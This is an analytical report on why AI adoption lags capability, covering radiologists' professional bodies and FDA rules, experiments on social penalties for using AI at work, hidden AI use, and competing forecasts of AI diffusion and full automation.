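American radiologists' professional bodies support AI that assists radiologists and oppose AI that replaces them. In 2020 the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) asked the FDA to slow its work on tools that operate without a radiologist, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Leaders Urge Proceeding with Caution with Autonomous AI* (2020). The request also covered software that only identifies normal scans (Ridley, *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*).

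They have also defended the FDA's reviews. In January 2021 the government proposed to end reviews for several kinds of imaging AI. Both bodies objected, and the Biden administration dropped the plan, according to AuntMinnie. In October 2025 the manufacturer Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt some new tools from review if their maker already had a similar product on the market. RSNA objected that few such tools had gone through prospective clinical trials, which follow patients forward in time.

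The FDA refused the request on 1 April 2026. Most of the 45 or so public comments had opposed it, but Carey's account suggests that the agency had enough reason to refuse without them. Over several years, the agency had put on hold every application it eventually cleared in one product category, each time partly because of problems with performance testing. The exemption would have covered only tools that assist radiologists, so it would not have allowed software to read scans alone.

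The ACR's own letter about the request was more flexible. It listed conditions under which the FDA could grant the exemption, including that the main users should be able to interpret the images without AI. Its stated aim was "augmenting—rather than substituting for—expert clinical judgment". The condition on users would protect patients from people who can't spot the software's mistakes, and it would also require a radiologist or similar specialist however good the software became.

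The American College of Radiology is making it easier to use AI under a radiologist's supervision. In 2026 its council approved the college's first practice standard for imaging AI (The Cancer Letter, *American College of Radiology approves first ever Practice Parameter*). Ten pilot sites will try its AI accreditation programme in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*). The extra paperwork may discourage small practices, but accreditation could reassure hospitals that have hesitated to buy AI.

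### Attempts to do without the doctor

Some hospital leaders now want to use AI without a radiologist. In March 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" if regulators allowed it, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*. He proposed that AI read scans first and radiologists check any it flagged as abnormal. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital system with tight finances, said it would be "a game-changer".

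David Lubarsky, who heads a hospital network north of the city, told the same audience that negative results from its breast-screening AI were wrong only about three times in 10,000 for women not at high risk. But only about 50 in every 10,000 women screened have a cancer that screening would find, so a test that cleared everybody would be wrong about only 50 of them. In the Swedish trial, about 16 in every 10,000 women in the AI group learned between screenings that they had cancer, so Lubarsky's figure may come from a shorter follow-up.

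Radiologists reacted angrily to Katz's suggestion. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only readings would immediately harm and kill patients. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reports that Jack Brunner, the head of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, called the suggestion unrealistic and unhelpful. Both sides have a stake in the outcome, since AI-only readings could threaten radiologists' jobs and help Katz balance his budget.

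New York could not make this change by itself. Federal law requires a qualified physician to interpret mammograms, and Medicare would still refuse to pay. In January 2026 the FDA confirmed that it regulates any software that analyses medical images to recommend a diagnosis, as the American College of Radiology explains. Katz's remarks suggest that some hospitals would use AI alone if the law allowed it, although a hospital chief risks little by saying so at a conference.

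European regulators have gone further. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received European clearance for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them (Constantin 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). Vara estimates that about 97% of screening mammograms are normal, and at least one radiologist still reads any that the software doesn't consider clearly normal (Pixel Magazine 2026, *IA alemã recebe primeira aprovação CE para dispensar radiologista*).

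Clearance lets a company sell the software, but screening programmes decide whether to use it. The Lithuanian company Oxipit got a similar clearance for normal chest X-rays in 2022, yet radiologists still read most chest X-rays in Europe. If AI reading spreads much faster in Europe than in the United States over the next few years, American rules will be the most likely reason.

Utah has shown that a state can loosen medical licensing without repealing it. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a pilot that began on 5 October 2026 and lets an AI from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to new patients. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions after they are made. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample. Another company's AI could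 already renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications.

A state could do the same for scans, with a radiologist checking every reading at first. But the acne pilot covers only a short list of creams and other topical treatments, where a mistake is rarely dangerous. A missed cancer can be fatal. A state also can't waive the FDA's review or Medicare's payment rule. The pilot suggests that licensing is less rigid than it looks, but it doesn't show that AI will soon read scans alone.

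### How much of the delay comes from solidarity

Different evidence would test each explanation for why radiologists still read scans.

| Explanation | What it can explain | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Rising demand and other duties | Why hospitals still hire radiologists | Hiring after the number of scans stops growing |
| Weak software | Most of the delay, for most scans | Trials of AI reading alone across many kinds of scan |
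| Liability | Why hospitals want a signature | Adoption where the software's maker accepts liability |
| Payment rules | Slow purchases of AI tools; no AI-only readings | Use in veterans' hospitals, which depend much less on Medicare fees |
| Licensing | Why reading stayed in the country | A pilot like Utah's for scans |
| Professional bodies | The timing of changes to the rules | Cases where a regulator's own evidence favoured a change but it gave way to their objections |

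It's hard to say how much of the delay each explanation accounts for, because several of them could each be enough to stop AI from reading scans without a radiologist. If the ACR had supported Katz's plan, Medicare still wouldn't have paid for the readings. The professional bodies' influence would be visible only after the other obstacles were gone.

For most kinds of scan, solidarity has probably caused almost none of the delay since 2016, because no software could have done the whole job. The strongest case for a delay is normal mammograms, but even there solidarity could account for at most about three years, because the Swedish trial published its interim results in 2023. Payment rules, federal law and ordinary caution about an unproven use probably explain most of that time. The professional bodies may have added up to a year by urging the FDA to go slowly, but there is no direct evidence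 that the agency would otherwise have moved faster.

Solidarity could matter more once software can read most scans as well as a radiologist. Hospitals would then want to use it without one, and the professional bodies' views on licensing and payment could determine when they are allowed to. The rules that kept American scans from being read in India have lasted for more than twenty years.

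## Does fear of colleagues' judgement reduce the use of AI?

Even without a rule against AI, colleagues can discourage a worker from using it by thinking less of those who do. Experiments have repeatedly found this disapproval, and in one field experiment workers relied on AI less when an evaluator could see them using it. In ordinary workplaces, many people seem to use AI anyway and keep quiet about it.

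### Holding back output on the factory floor

From November 1931 to May 1932, researchers watched 14 men assemble telephone switching equipment at Western Electric's Hawthorne Works, near Chicago. The company paid the men according to the group's total output, so each man earned more if the others worked faster. Yet the men had settled on two finished units as a proper day's work. They mocked faster colleagues with names like "speed king" and hit them on the upper arm. Fritz Roethlisberger and William Dickson reported in *Management and the Worker* (1939) that the men expected the company to cut pay rates or jobs if output rose.

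The sociologist Donald Roy found a similar limit when he worked as a drill operator in a Chicago machine shop in 1944–45. On jobs with a generous piece rate, the operators stopped at about $1.25 an hour, because they thought management would cut the rate if they earned more. They still found faster methods, but hid them from the staff who timed each job and spent the time they saved talking or resting.

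Both norms limited output, which colleagues could count. Colleagues can't easily see who uses a chatbot, so a norm against using one is harder to enforce. Roy's operators also show that workers can restrict output while adopting better methods. An office worker who drafts a report with AI in an hour and submits it at the end of the day does much the same. If many workers did this, AI could spread quickly through an office without raising output.

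### Incompetent or disloyal

The Hawthorne men punished colleagues for being disloyal and harming the group, whereas most research on AI concerns the competence penalty. People who look down on AI users because they doubt the tool or think it is for the lazy should change their minds as the tool improves and they start using it themselves, but those who think AI users are helping to destroy the trade will have more reason to object.

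The largest set of experiments on the competence penalty is by Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, with 4,439 participants. Dolan (2025), in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, describes the four studies:

- In the first, 497 people imagined using either generative AI or an ordinary dashboard tool at work. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to find them lazier, less competent and easier to replace.
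- In the second, 1,215 people read about employees who had help from AI, help from a colleague, or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier and less competent than either of the others, whatever the employee's age, gender or job.
- In the third, 1,718 people chose between job candidates, and their pay depended on how well their choice performed. Those who didn't use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't use it either, while frequent users were more likely to choose a daily user.
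- In the fourth, 1,006 people judged candidates for manual tasks, such as handwriting notes, or digital ones, such as writing personalised emails. For the digital tasks the penalty disappeared, and participants even thought AI users slightly better suited to the work.

The participants were judging strangers from a few lines of text. Reif told Dolan that the penalty might be weaker among people who already know each other's work.

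Phyliss Jia Gai, Jiayi Hou and Yanping Tu asked 1,026 software engineers at a large Chinese technology company to review the same piece of Python code, and told some of them that its author had used AI. Those reviewers rated the author's competence 9% lower, according to *Research*, a summary of the experiment by Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025). Dataconomy's *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (2025) gives the ratings as 6.80 without AI and 6.18 with it, on an 11-point scale. Reviewers did not rate the code itself significantly lower. The competence rating dropped by 0.83 points for female authors and 0.41 for male ones.

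Doctors face a larger penalty. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, surveyed 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins hospitals in August and September 2024. Each read about a physician treating a patient with diabetes and rated the physician's clinical skill from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.93 for a physician who didn't use AI, 3.79 for one who relied mainly on AI, and 4.99 for one who used it to check a decision. Presenting AI as a check reduced the penalty by a little over half.

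But some of this penalty may be a reasonable judgement. The clinicians rated generative AI's usefulness for accurate assessment at 4.30 out of 7, just above the midpoint. Someone with that opinion of the tool could fairly doubt a colleague who relied on it to choose a drug. The experiment with engineers is better evidence of prejudice because the reviewers could inspect the work.

People will also pay to punish AI users. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, told 491 people in Britain about others who had earned a £1 bonus by counting emojis in a grid, some with an AI's help. Each participant had 40p and could spend any of it to destroy part of a bonus, at 1p for every 5p destroyed. They destroyed an average of about 10% of the bonus of people who had no access to AI, and 36% of the bonus of those who used it for all five tasks. The median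 for the latter group was only 20%, so a minority of harsh punishers raised the average.

The participants in that experiment didn't share a trade, and none stood to lose work, so solidarity can't explain the punishment. Niszczota and Grützner attribute it to a sense that people should earn money through effort. Participants also distrusted denials, destroying 11.5% of the bonus of people who claimed not to have used AI, compared with 9.7% when they could see that someone hadn't used it.

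Workers who use AI also get less everyday cooperation from colleagues. According to *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026), the software company Atlassian found that employees were less willing to recommend a colleague for a project if the colleague had disclosed using AI, even when the work was equally good. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* links working with AI to less help from coworkers, who see the person as dependent on it.

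### Does the fear change what workers do?

A penalty slows adoption only if workers expect it and act accordingly. The field experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* is the best test of this. In July 2025 the economist David Almog hired 450 American freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork to sort blurred pictures into 16 categories. Workers chose a category, then saw an AI's suggestion and could switch to it. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time, and that an HR specialist's score would influence who got a second job at double the pay.

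In one group, the specialist would see only how many answers each worker got right. In the others, the specialist would also see how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. Workers switched in 30.5% of cases when their switching was private and 26.2% when it was visible. Accuracy was also lower when switching was visible, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%, a difference of between one and two mistakes in a job of 50 pictures.

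This fear seemed unnecessary because the instructions told workers that the specialist would judge them only on how accurate they would be at the same task with the same AI. Telling one group that the specialist already knew about their strong records didn't help either. Almog also fixed the number of second jobs in advance, so workers had no reason to fear that using AI would leave less work for everyone. The experiment therefore isolates the competence penalty, but it provides no evidence about loyalty to other workers.

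The observer was an evaluator with influence over pay, not a peer. Fear of a manager's judgement is probably stronger than fear of a colleague's, so colleagues alone could have a smaller effect. But the workers shared the prejudice they feared. When Almog rehired some of them and asked them to rate one another, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer, even though their own pay depended on picking an accurate partner.

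Even with the 4.3-point drop, these workers still took the AI's advice in more than a quarter of cases. The effect could be larger in a job where evaluators watch for AI use all year, or smaller if workers there learn that nobody minds.

At the Chinese technology company, an AI coding tool was available on every company device and a dedicated team promoted it for a year, but only 41% of engineers had ever used it, according to HR Reporter's *'Competence penalty'*. Engineers who expected a larger competence penalty were less likely to have adopted the tool, even after Gai and her colleagues controlled for the engineers' other opinions of AI. This is a correlation, and engineers who privately doubt the tool may also assume that their colleagues do.

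Women at the company had more to fear, and 31% of them had used the tool, compared with 43% of men. But if women had adopted it at the same rate as men, the overall rate would have been only two points higher, because about five in six engineers were men. Fear may have held back men too, but we can't judge by how much from the gender gap. The overall rate of 41% could also be low because many engineers found the tool unhelpful.

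### When using AI counts as betrayal

Many creative workers object to AI for reasons unrelated to competence. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) cites a 2026 study in which 99% of the visual artists polled disliked AI and 85% refused to use it at all. The artists interviewed in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) objected that developers had trained models on artists' work without permission. One compared this to tracing, or copying another fan artist's drawing without consent or credit, which the fan art community already condemns.

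Several creative organisations wrote such objections into their rules in 2025 and 2026. In December 2025 the Indie Game Awards withdrew two prizes, including Game of the Year, from *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* because its studio had used generative AI during development. The same month, the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association announced that works written partly with a language model could compete for its Nebula Awards if the writers disclosed it. Members protested, and within days the association barred all such works. In January 2026 San Diego Comic-Con banned AI images from its art show after artists complained about a rule that had allowed them.

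The competence penalty can't explain the Indie Game Awards decision, because the judges had already named the game the best of the year. New Zealand's main book awards went further in late 2025 and ruled out two books because their covers, which the authors had not designed, contained AI-generated images.

It is unclear whether these bans reduce the use of AI. *Clair Obscur* had sold millions of copies and had just won the top prize at The Game Awards, a much larger event. Few writers have a realistic chance of a Nebula, and those who do can use a chatbot without disclosing it, as most of the AI users in BookBub's survey of authors did.

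The most direct evidence of peers enforcing a norm comes from Chinese online communities where people commission anime-style drawings. Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026), in *But Can You Draw It Live?*, interviewed 17 members of a community that expects its artists to oppose AI publicly. Anyone who suspects an artist of secretly using AI can propose an *AI duidu*, a livestreamed drawing bet. The accuser chooses what the artist must draw, often revealing it only after the stream begins. Both sides usually deposit two to three times the price of the commission with an intermediary. Recognised artists and experienced buyers then vote on whether the artist used AI for the disputed picture. In one case, 157 of 202 voters decided that the artist had used AI.

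An artist who turns down the bet may look guilty. Many of these disputes ended before a vote, and none of the interviewees had taken part in one that the artist won. One accused artist reported cyberbullying to the police. The threat is serious, but Shen and colleagues did not measure how many artists gave up AI because of it.

Without a livestream, the community would struggle to catch artists who use AI. Shen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 12,500 people told AI images from real ones correctly only about 62% of the time. If people are equally accurate with both kinds, they will suspect 62% of AI images and 38% of human ones, so using AI raises an artist's risk of suspicion by only 24 percentage points. That is below the 40% chance of detection that a norm needed in the earlier tipping model.

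Loyalty among artists also explains only part of these disputes. The community complained mainly that artists misrepresented how much work they had done, and secondly that they might feed a client's character designs into a model without permission. Many of the accusers were customers. A survey that Shen and colleagues cite found that 79% of respondents would not pay the same price for AI art as for human art, so an artist who secretly uses AI is charging for something the buyer didn't get. Customer demand would discourage the use of AI here even if artists felt no loyalty to one another.

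Customers sometimes enforce the norm against AI art on artists' behalf. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026) quotes Steam reviews from players who enjoyed a game but marked it down for using AI art. Some worried that AI would displace artists. A studio that avoids AI art may therefore fear its buyers' reaction more than its own illustrators' judgement.

Simon Friis and James Riley tested how much the public's objections to automation depend on the quality of AI. They asked 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations, first with today's AI in mind and then with AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. The share of occupations that respondents supported automating rose from 30% to 58%, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Allwork.Space's *Americans Support AI Taking 30% of Jobs, According to New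 Study* (2026) reports that respondents had strong moral objections to automating only about 12% of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and artists.

Artists therefore have public backing that clerks and data-entry workers lack. Opponents of AI can also be hard to persuade. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes surveys in which a majority of Americans who opposed AI said they would still oppose it if it proved safe and beneficial. This is compatible with Friis and Riley's result, because it concerns most opponents of AI, not most of the public. Both studies measure opinions, and people who object to an AI children's author in a survey may still buy a book written by AI.

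### Hiding AI instead of giving it up

Workers who fear disapproval can avoid AI or hide their use of it, and hiding it is usually easier. For *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Some took pride in removing the signs of AI from their work because they thought doing it well proved their expertise. The paper also cites a 2024 survey in which 53% of employees did not tell their employers about their AI use.

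In *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), a study of 19 computing students, most also hid their AI use from classmates and instructors. They closed tabs or dimmed their screens, and kept their use secret even though they felt guilty about it. Eight of them did tell close friends or people who already used AI openly, though. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) explains that freelancers have a financial reason for secrecy, because their next job depends on clients' reviews.

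All three groups consist mostly or entirely of people who use AI, so these studies can't show how many others gave it up out of shame. They do show that people can feel ashamed of using AI and still use it regularly. Such people may not admit their use in surveys. Xia and colleagues cite research in which people reported using AI up to 40% less than they said others did. People may overestimate how much others use it, but if the whole gap were concealment, an occupation where half the workers used AI would look like one where 30% did. A forecaster who compared that 30% with what the technology could do would blame stigma for slow adoption, when most of the apparent delay came from workers not admitting they used AI.

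The artists' 85% refusal rate has the same weakness. An artist whose colleagues expect public opposition to AI has a reason to report refusing it, even if they use it in private. The true rate is probably still high, given how strongly artists feel about AI, but nobody has checked such answers against records of what artists do.

Hiding AI use can still slow its spread. One of the explanations given earlier for the S-curve is that people adopt a technology after learning about it from users they know. Xia and colleagues found that workers learned a lot about AI from colleagues, and that hiding its use gave them fewer chances to learn this way. A manager who doesn't know that staff use AI also can't reorganise the work around it, so secret use may save individuals time without changing how the firm operates. Roy's machinists also hid their shortcuts from management.

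Workers can't hide their use of AI as easily when the employer supplies it, because a company's own coding assistant or diagnostic tool can record who used it and when. Stigma should therefore reduce actual use of these tools more than it reduces use of a chatbot on someone's phone. Stigma doesn't affect the use of software that a firm installs to do a task without any worker choosing to use it.

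### When the employer wants AI used

If a manager expects everyone to use AI, using it signals something different to others, because a worker who does so is following instructions. A worker who doesn't use it may look slow or stubborn.

Danish evidence suggests that employers' encouragement matters a great deal. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including journalists, teachers and software developers. About 47% used AI chatbots where the employer did not encourage it, compared with 83% where the employer did. The gap in use between men and women was also smaller where employers encouraged it, as we would expect if encouragement made women less afraid of a penalty.

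The 36-point difference isn't all due to encouragement. Employers are more likely to promote AI where it is useful, and many also provide training and their own chatbots. Some workers may have avoided AI because they didn't know whether they were allowed to use it, rather than because of stigma. But the difference is large enough that any norm among colleagues against using AI can't have been very strong.

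*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had gone beyond encouraging AI use and ordered them to double their output with it. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. The Hawthorne men had held their output down because they feared such an order, but the developers evidently did not hold theirs down. They may have had less solidarity than the Hawthorne men, or less ability to refuse.

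Encouraging staff to use AI does not always work by itself, as the Chinese company found. Gai told HR Reporter that senior men who had not adopted the tool imposed the competence penalty most often. If the people who decide on promotions disapprove of AI, staff have good reason to ignore a campaign for it. Gai recommends that executives use the tools openly first.

Disapproval among colleagues seems to be a weak defence against an employer who insists on AI, unless a contract or law also protects the workers. Some of the visual artists described at the start gave in when employers or clients insisted on AI, while Politico's journalists could rely on a union contract.

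### Does the penalty fade as AI spreads?

The competence penalty seems to fade as more engineers use AI. In the engineers' experiment, it came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI. The published effect sizes imply that those reviewers lowered an AI user's competence rating by about 0.9 points, while reviewers who used the tool lowered it by about 0.04. If those penalties stayed constant, the average would fall to about 0.2 points when 80% of engineers used AI, and to less than 0.1 when 98% did.

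Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, tested this at Microsoft in October and November 2025. They asked 447 engineers, 97.8% of whom used AI to write code, to review the same four pieces of code. Each piece came with a randomly assigned note on whether its author had used AI, and a label describing the author as junior or very senior. The note about AI had no detectable effect on how reviewers rated the code or its author. The study was large enough to rule out a penalty of the size found in China.

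The same reviewers did mark down work by supposedly junior authors, so labels could influence them. Some may have overlooked the AI label, a single sentence in the description of the code, but at least some noticed it. Reviewers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 written comments on code with the label and 7 of 236 on the rest. Microsoft sells AI coding tools, so its engineers may be unusually comfortable with them.

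A more serious doubt is whether using AI changes people's minds. The people who adopt a tool first may be those who never looked down on it, and then the remaining sceptics will keep penalising its users. The Microsoft result counts against this, because almost everyone there had adopted AI, including people who would have been sceptics elsewhere. Regular AI users also punished heavy AI use less in Niszczota and Grützner's experiment, and frequent users in Reif and colleagues' studies were less likely to see AI users as lazy.

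Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann's findings are less encouraging. In 13 experiments, people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI, even if only for proofreading. Butler and colleagues report that the effect was smaller among people who liked technology but did not disappear. However, people who like technology don't necessarily use AI every day, so the study of Microsoft engineers is a better guide to a workplace where nearly everyone does.

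The penalty for using AI could still take years to fade in occupations where most users hide their use, because managers who never see competent colleagues using the tool have no reason to revise their opinion of it. An employer who makes AI use visible and normal can probably end the penalty much sooner than one who waits for attitudes to change.

Objections based on loyalty have not declined in the same way. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) cites the 2024 report of the Game Developers Conference, in which half of developers worked at studios that used generative AI and 42% had ethical concerns about it. In the conference's annual surveys, the share who thought generative AI was bad for the industry rose from 18% in 2024 to 30% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. The tools improved greatly over those years, so doubts about quality should have eased. Thousands of developers also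 lost their jobs, which would make anyone warier of a labour-saving tool.

In both 2025 and 2026, about a third of the developers surveyed used generative AI themselves, so the growing hostility did not noticeably reduce its use, although it may have prevented an increase. A studio that wants AI art can also hire someone willing to make it. Illustrators' disapproval is likely to matter most where players share it and refuse to buy the game.

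## What do AI forecasts assume about resistance from workers?

Few forecasters quantify how much union contracts, licences or disapproving colleagues will slow AI adoption. Sometimes this doesn't matter, because workers have almost no influence on the outcome being forecast.

### Capability, deployment and full automation

A capability forecast is about what AI systems will be able to do by a given date. A deployment forecast is about how many people or firms will use them, or for how much of their work. A full-automation forecast is about when machines will do all the work of an occupation.

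Workers have little influence over how capable AI becomes. Illustrators who refuse to use an image generator don't stop its developer from improving it. Workers might slow AI development slightly if courts let them keep their work out of training data, and construction unions may speed it up by helping to get data centres built. Apart from these effects, a capability forecast can safely leave out worker resistance.

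Deploying AI depends on workers much more than developing it does, because somebody has to choose to use a tool or let it into the workplace. Full automation is the most vulnerable to resistance, since a job can survive if a law, contract or payment rule reserves even one of its tasks for a person. Medicare's rule on final readings could protect radiologists' jobs in this way. Hinton's forecast about radiologists went wrong partly because he inferred from what software could detect in a scan that hospitals would not need radiologists.

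### What adoption figures can show

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune cited in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily.

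The Census figure counts firms, so a bakery with five staff counts as much as a bank. Suppose 90 firms have five workers each and ten have 500 each. If all ten large firms and 15 of the small ones use AI, 25% of firms use it, but those firms employ 93% of the workers. Gallup's headline figure is based on a loose definition of use that includes people who asked a chatbot only a few questions all year.

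Neither figure shows why adoption isn't higher. AI might be worth using at only 25% of businesses, all of which use it. Or it might be worth using at 50%, with staff, regulation or habit holding back half of them. The Census Bureau would report 25% in both cases, but the forecasts should differ. If better AI became worthwhile for 80% of businesses, adoption would rise to 80% in the first case but to only 40% in the second, unless the obstacles weakened.

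Even in the second case, workers might have little to do with the obstacles. A firm may be worried about liability, or its managers may not have worked out what to use AI for. In the Danish survey described earlier, far more workers used chatbots where their employer encouraged it. This suggests that adoption depends on more than capability, but it doesn't show that solidarity is one of the other factors.

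Comparing industries gives limited evidence about why AI adoption is slow. The Census Bureau counts software publishers together with book and newspaper publishers, so the 60% figure doesn't show that an industry full of writers who dislike AI has embraced it. Programmers have adopted AI quickly, but AI is very good at writing code, and few programmers have a union or need a licence. Their quick adoption therefore fits both the view that weak AI slows adoption and the view that institutions do.

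### Is "diffusion lag" an excuse?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known defenders of the view that institutions set the pace of AI adoption. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguished between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and deciding to adopt them. They argued that each step has its own speed limit and that the large economic effects will take decades, as they did with electricity.

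Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the transformation of society more than progress in capabilities will. They list professional norms and political pushback among the bottlenecks, along with regulation and organisational inertia. Their forecast therefore explicitly includes resistance, but they don't estimate its relative importance, for example whether a nurses' union matters more or less than a hospital's slow purchasing department.

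They also don't treat these bottlenecks as permanent. They criticise people who want technology to fit existing professions, citing bans on AI legal advice and resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. If reformers removed such barriers, adoption would speed up, so the original essay's estimate of decades depends partly on politics.

Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, also thinks society has more inertia now than in earlier technological revolutions. He points out that AI has given most people few tangible new goods. The public would therefore have a reason to be unenthusiastic even if no worker felt loyalty to a trade.

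The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that people who blame slow adoption on diffusion are glossing over what the models can't do. Borrowing a comparison from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, he wrote that skilled immigrants join a new economy almost immediately, so AI with the same abilities should join it quickly too. AI would even have advantages over a human recruit, because it could read a company's messages and files in minutes, and an employer who had tested one copy would know what the next would be like, whereas hiring a person is always a risk.

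Patel attributed low adoption to models' inability to learn on the job. He described a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and a job involves hundreds of such small judgements. A person learns them without a separate training programme for each.

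The comparison between AI and immigrant workers is weaker than it looks in licensed occupations. A foreign doctor, however skilled, can't start treating Americans on arrival, and most of the radiologists in India who could have read American scans cheaply never got to. Immigrants also come in limited numbers and can join the union. An AI that can do a job can do it for every employer at once, so workers in that job have far more reason to organise against it.

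Patel's side can reasonably reply that most employed Americans have neither a licence nor a union, so formal barriers would leave most jobs open to AI. The AIs that Byrnes compares to immigrants would also be entrepreneurial. A new firm that starts with AI workers has no existing staff to object. Established firms would then have to copy it or lose customers.

Patel's argument from revenue is less convincing. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he reasoned that AI companies earned about 10,000 times less because their models were nowhere near as capable. But revenue depends on price as well as usefulness. If competition drove the price of AI labour down to 1% of a human wage, AI could do $30 trillion worth of work and bring in only $300 billion. That would still explain only a factor of 100 in the 10,000-fold gap. The other factor of 100 would have to come from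 weak models or slow adoption, and we can't tell which from revenue alone.

### Patel's new forecast and Erdil's slower one

Patel has since changed his mind about capability. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. His main reason is that AI has improved extremely fast at problems whose answers can be checked, such as mathematical proofs, and he thinks much AI research is of this kind. If AI could do that research as well as the best people, it could compress many years of progress into one.

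This revision concerns what AI will be able to do. Together with his December 2025 argument, it implies that AI would spread through most office work very soon after 2030. Someone who accepted the new date but agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about diffusion would expect the same AI to exist by 2030, but would expect most workplaces to take much longer to change.

The two sides partly agree about present-day AI. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel said that current systems were worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 could solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics but couldn't edit his videos. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. Both therefore attribute some of today's slow adoption to AI's limitations. They disagree about what will happen once AI can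 learn a job the way a new employee does, and current adoption figures can't settle the question.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects slower progress than Patel does, for a different reason. He doubts that better software alone, running on a fixed stock of chips, could produce years of progress in months. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave about a 20% chance that rapidly self-improving AI would surpass every human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

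Workers play no part in that reasoning, so a late date does not show that a forecaster has allowed for resistance. Erdil's views have also changed quickly. In April 2025, he and Tamay Besiroglu told Patel that artificial general intelligence was about three decades away. A forecaster who adds a few years to such a date for resistance is adjusting an estimate that can change by much more within two years.

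In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) accepts that recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development, could make past technologies a poor guide. But he argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. His best reply to Patel is that displacing workers rapidly would provoke opposition. He told a conference of AI researchers that if they let AI do much of their work without "setting clear boundaries", the political backlash would grow.

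That nearly requires AI researchers to have an occupational norm of their own, and there is little sign of one at the leading companies. Patel cites OpenAI's figures for its researchers, which show that the heaviest tenth of AI users went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of summer 2026 to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Narayanan's point about a backlash is stronger for the wider economy. But as AI improves, the threatened workers will have more reason to resist and, if Comin and Hobijn are right about the capability gap, less chance of succeeding. It isn't clear which effect will be larger.

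### The 69-year gap in surveys of researchers

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. For the similar question of when every occupation would be fully automatable, the forecast reached 50% only in 2116.

Respondents were told in both questions to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore any part of the work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. An occupation therefore counts as "automatable" if machines could do it better and more cheaply, whether or not anyone lets them. The 69 years between these dates should not reflect any allowance for regulation, custom or resistance. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates ought to be almost the same.

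The wording probably produced much of the gap. Before the researchers gave a date for all occupations, they answered questions about particular ones, including surgeons, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. This may have made them think of harder cases than the word "task" did. Both forecasts were supposed to exclude resistance, but some researchers may have allowed for it anyway, and nobody knows how many years that would have added.

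The answers were also unstable. A similar survey a year earlier gave 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, so the gap shrank from 104 years to 69 in one year, even though the way workers resist technology had not changed.

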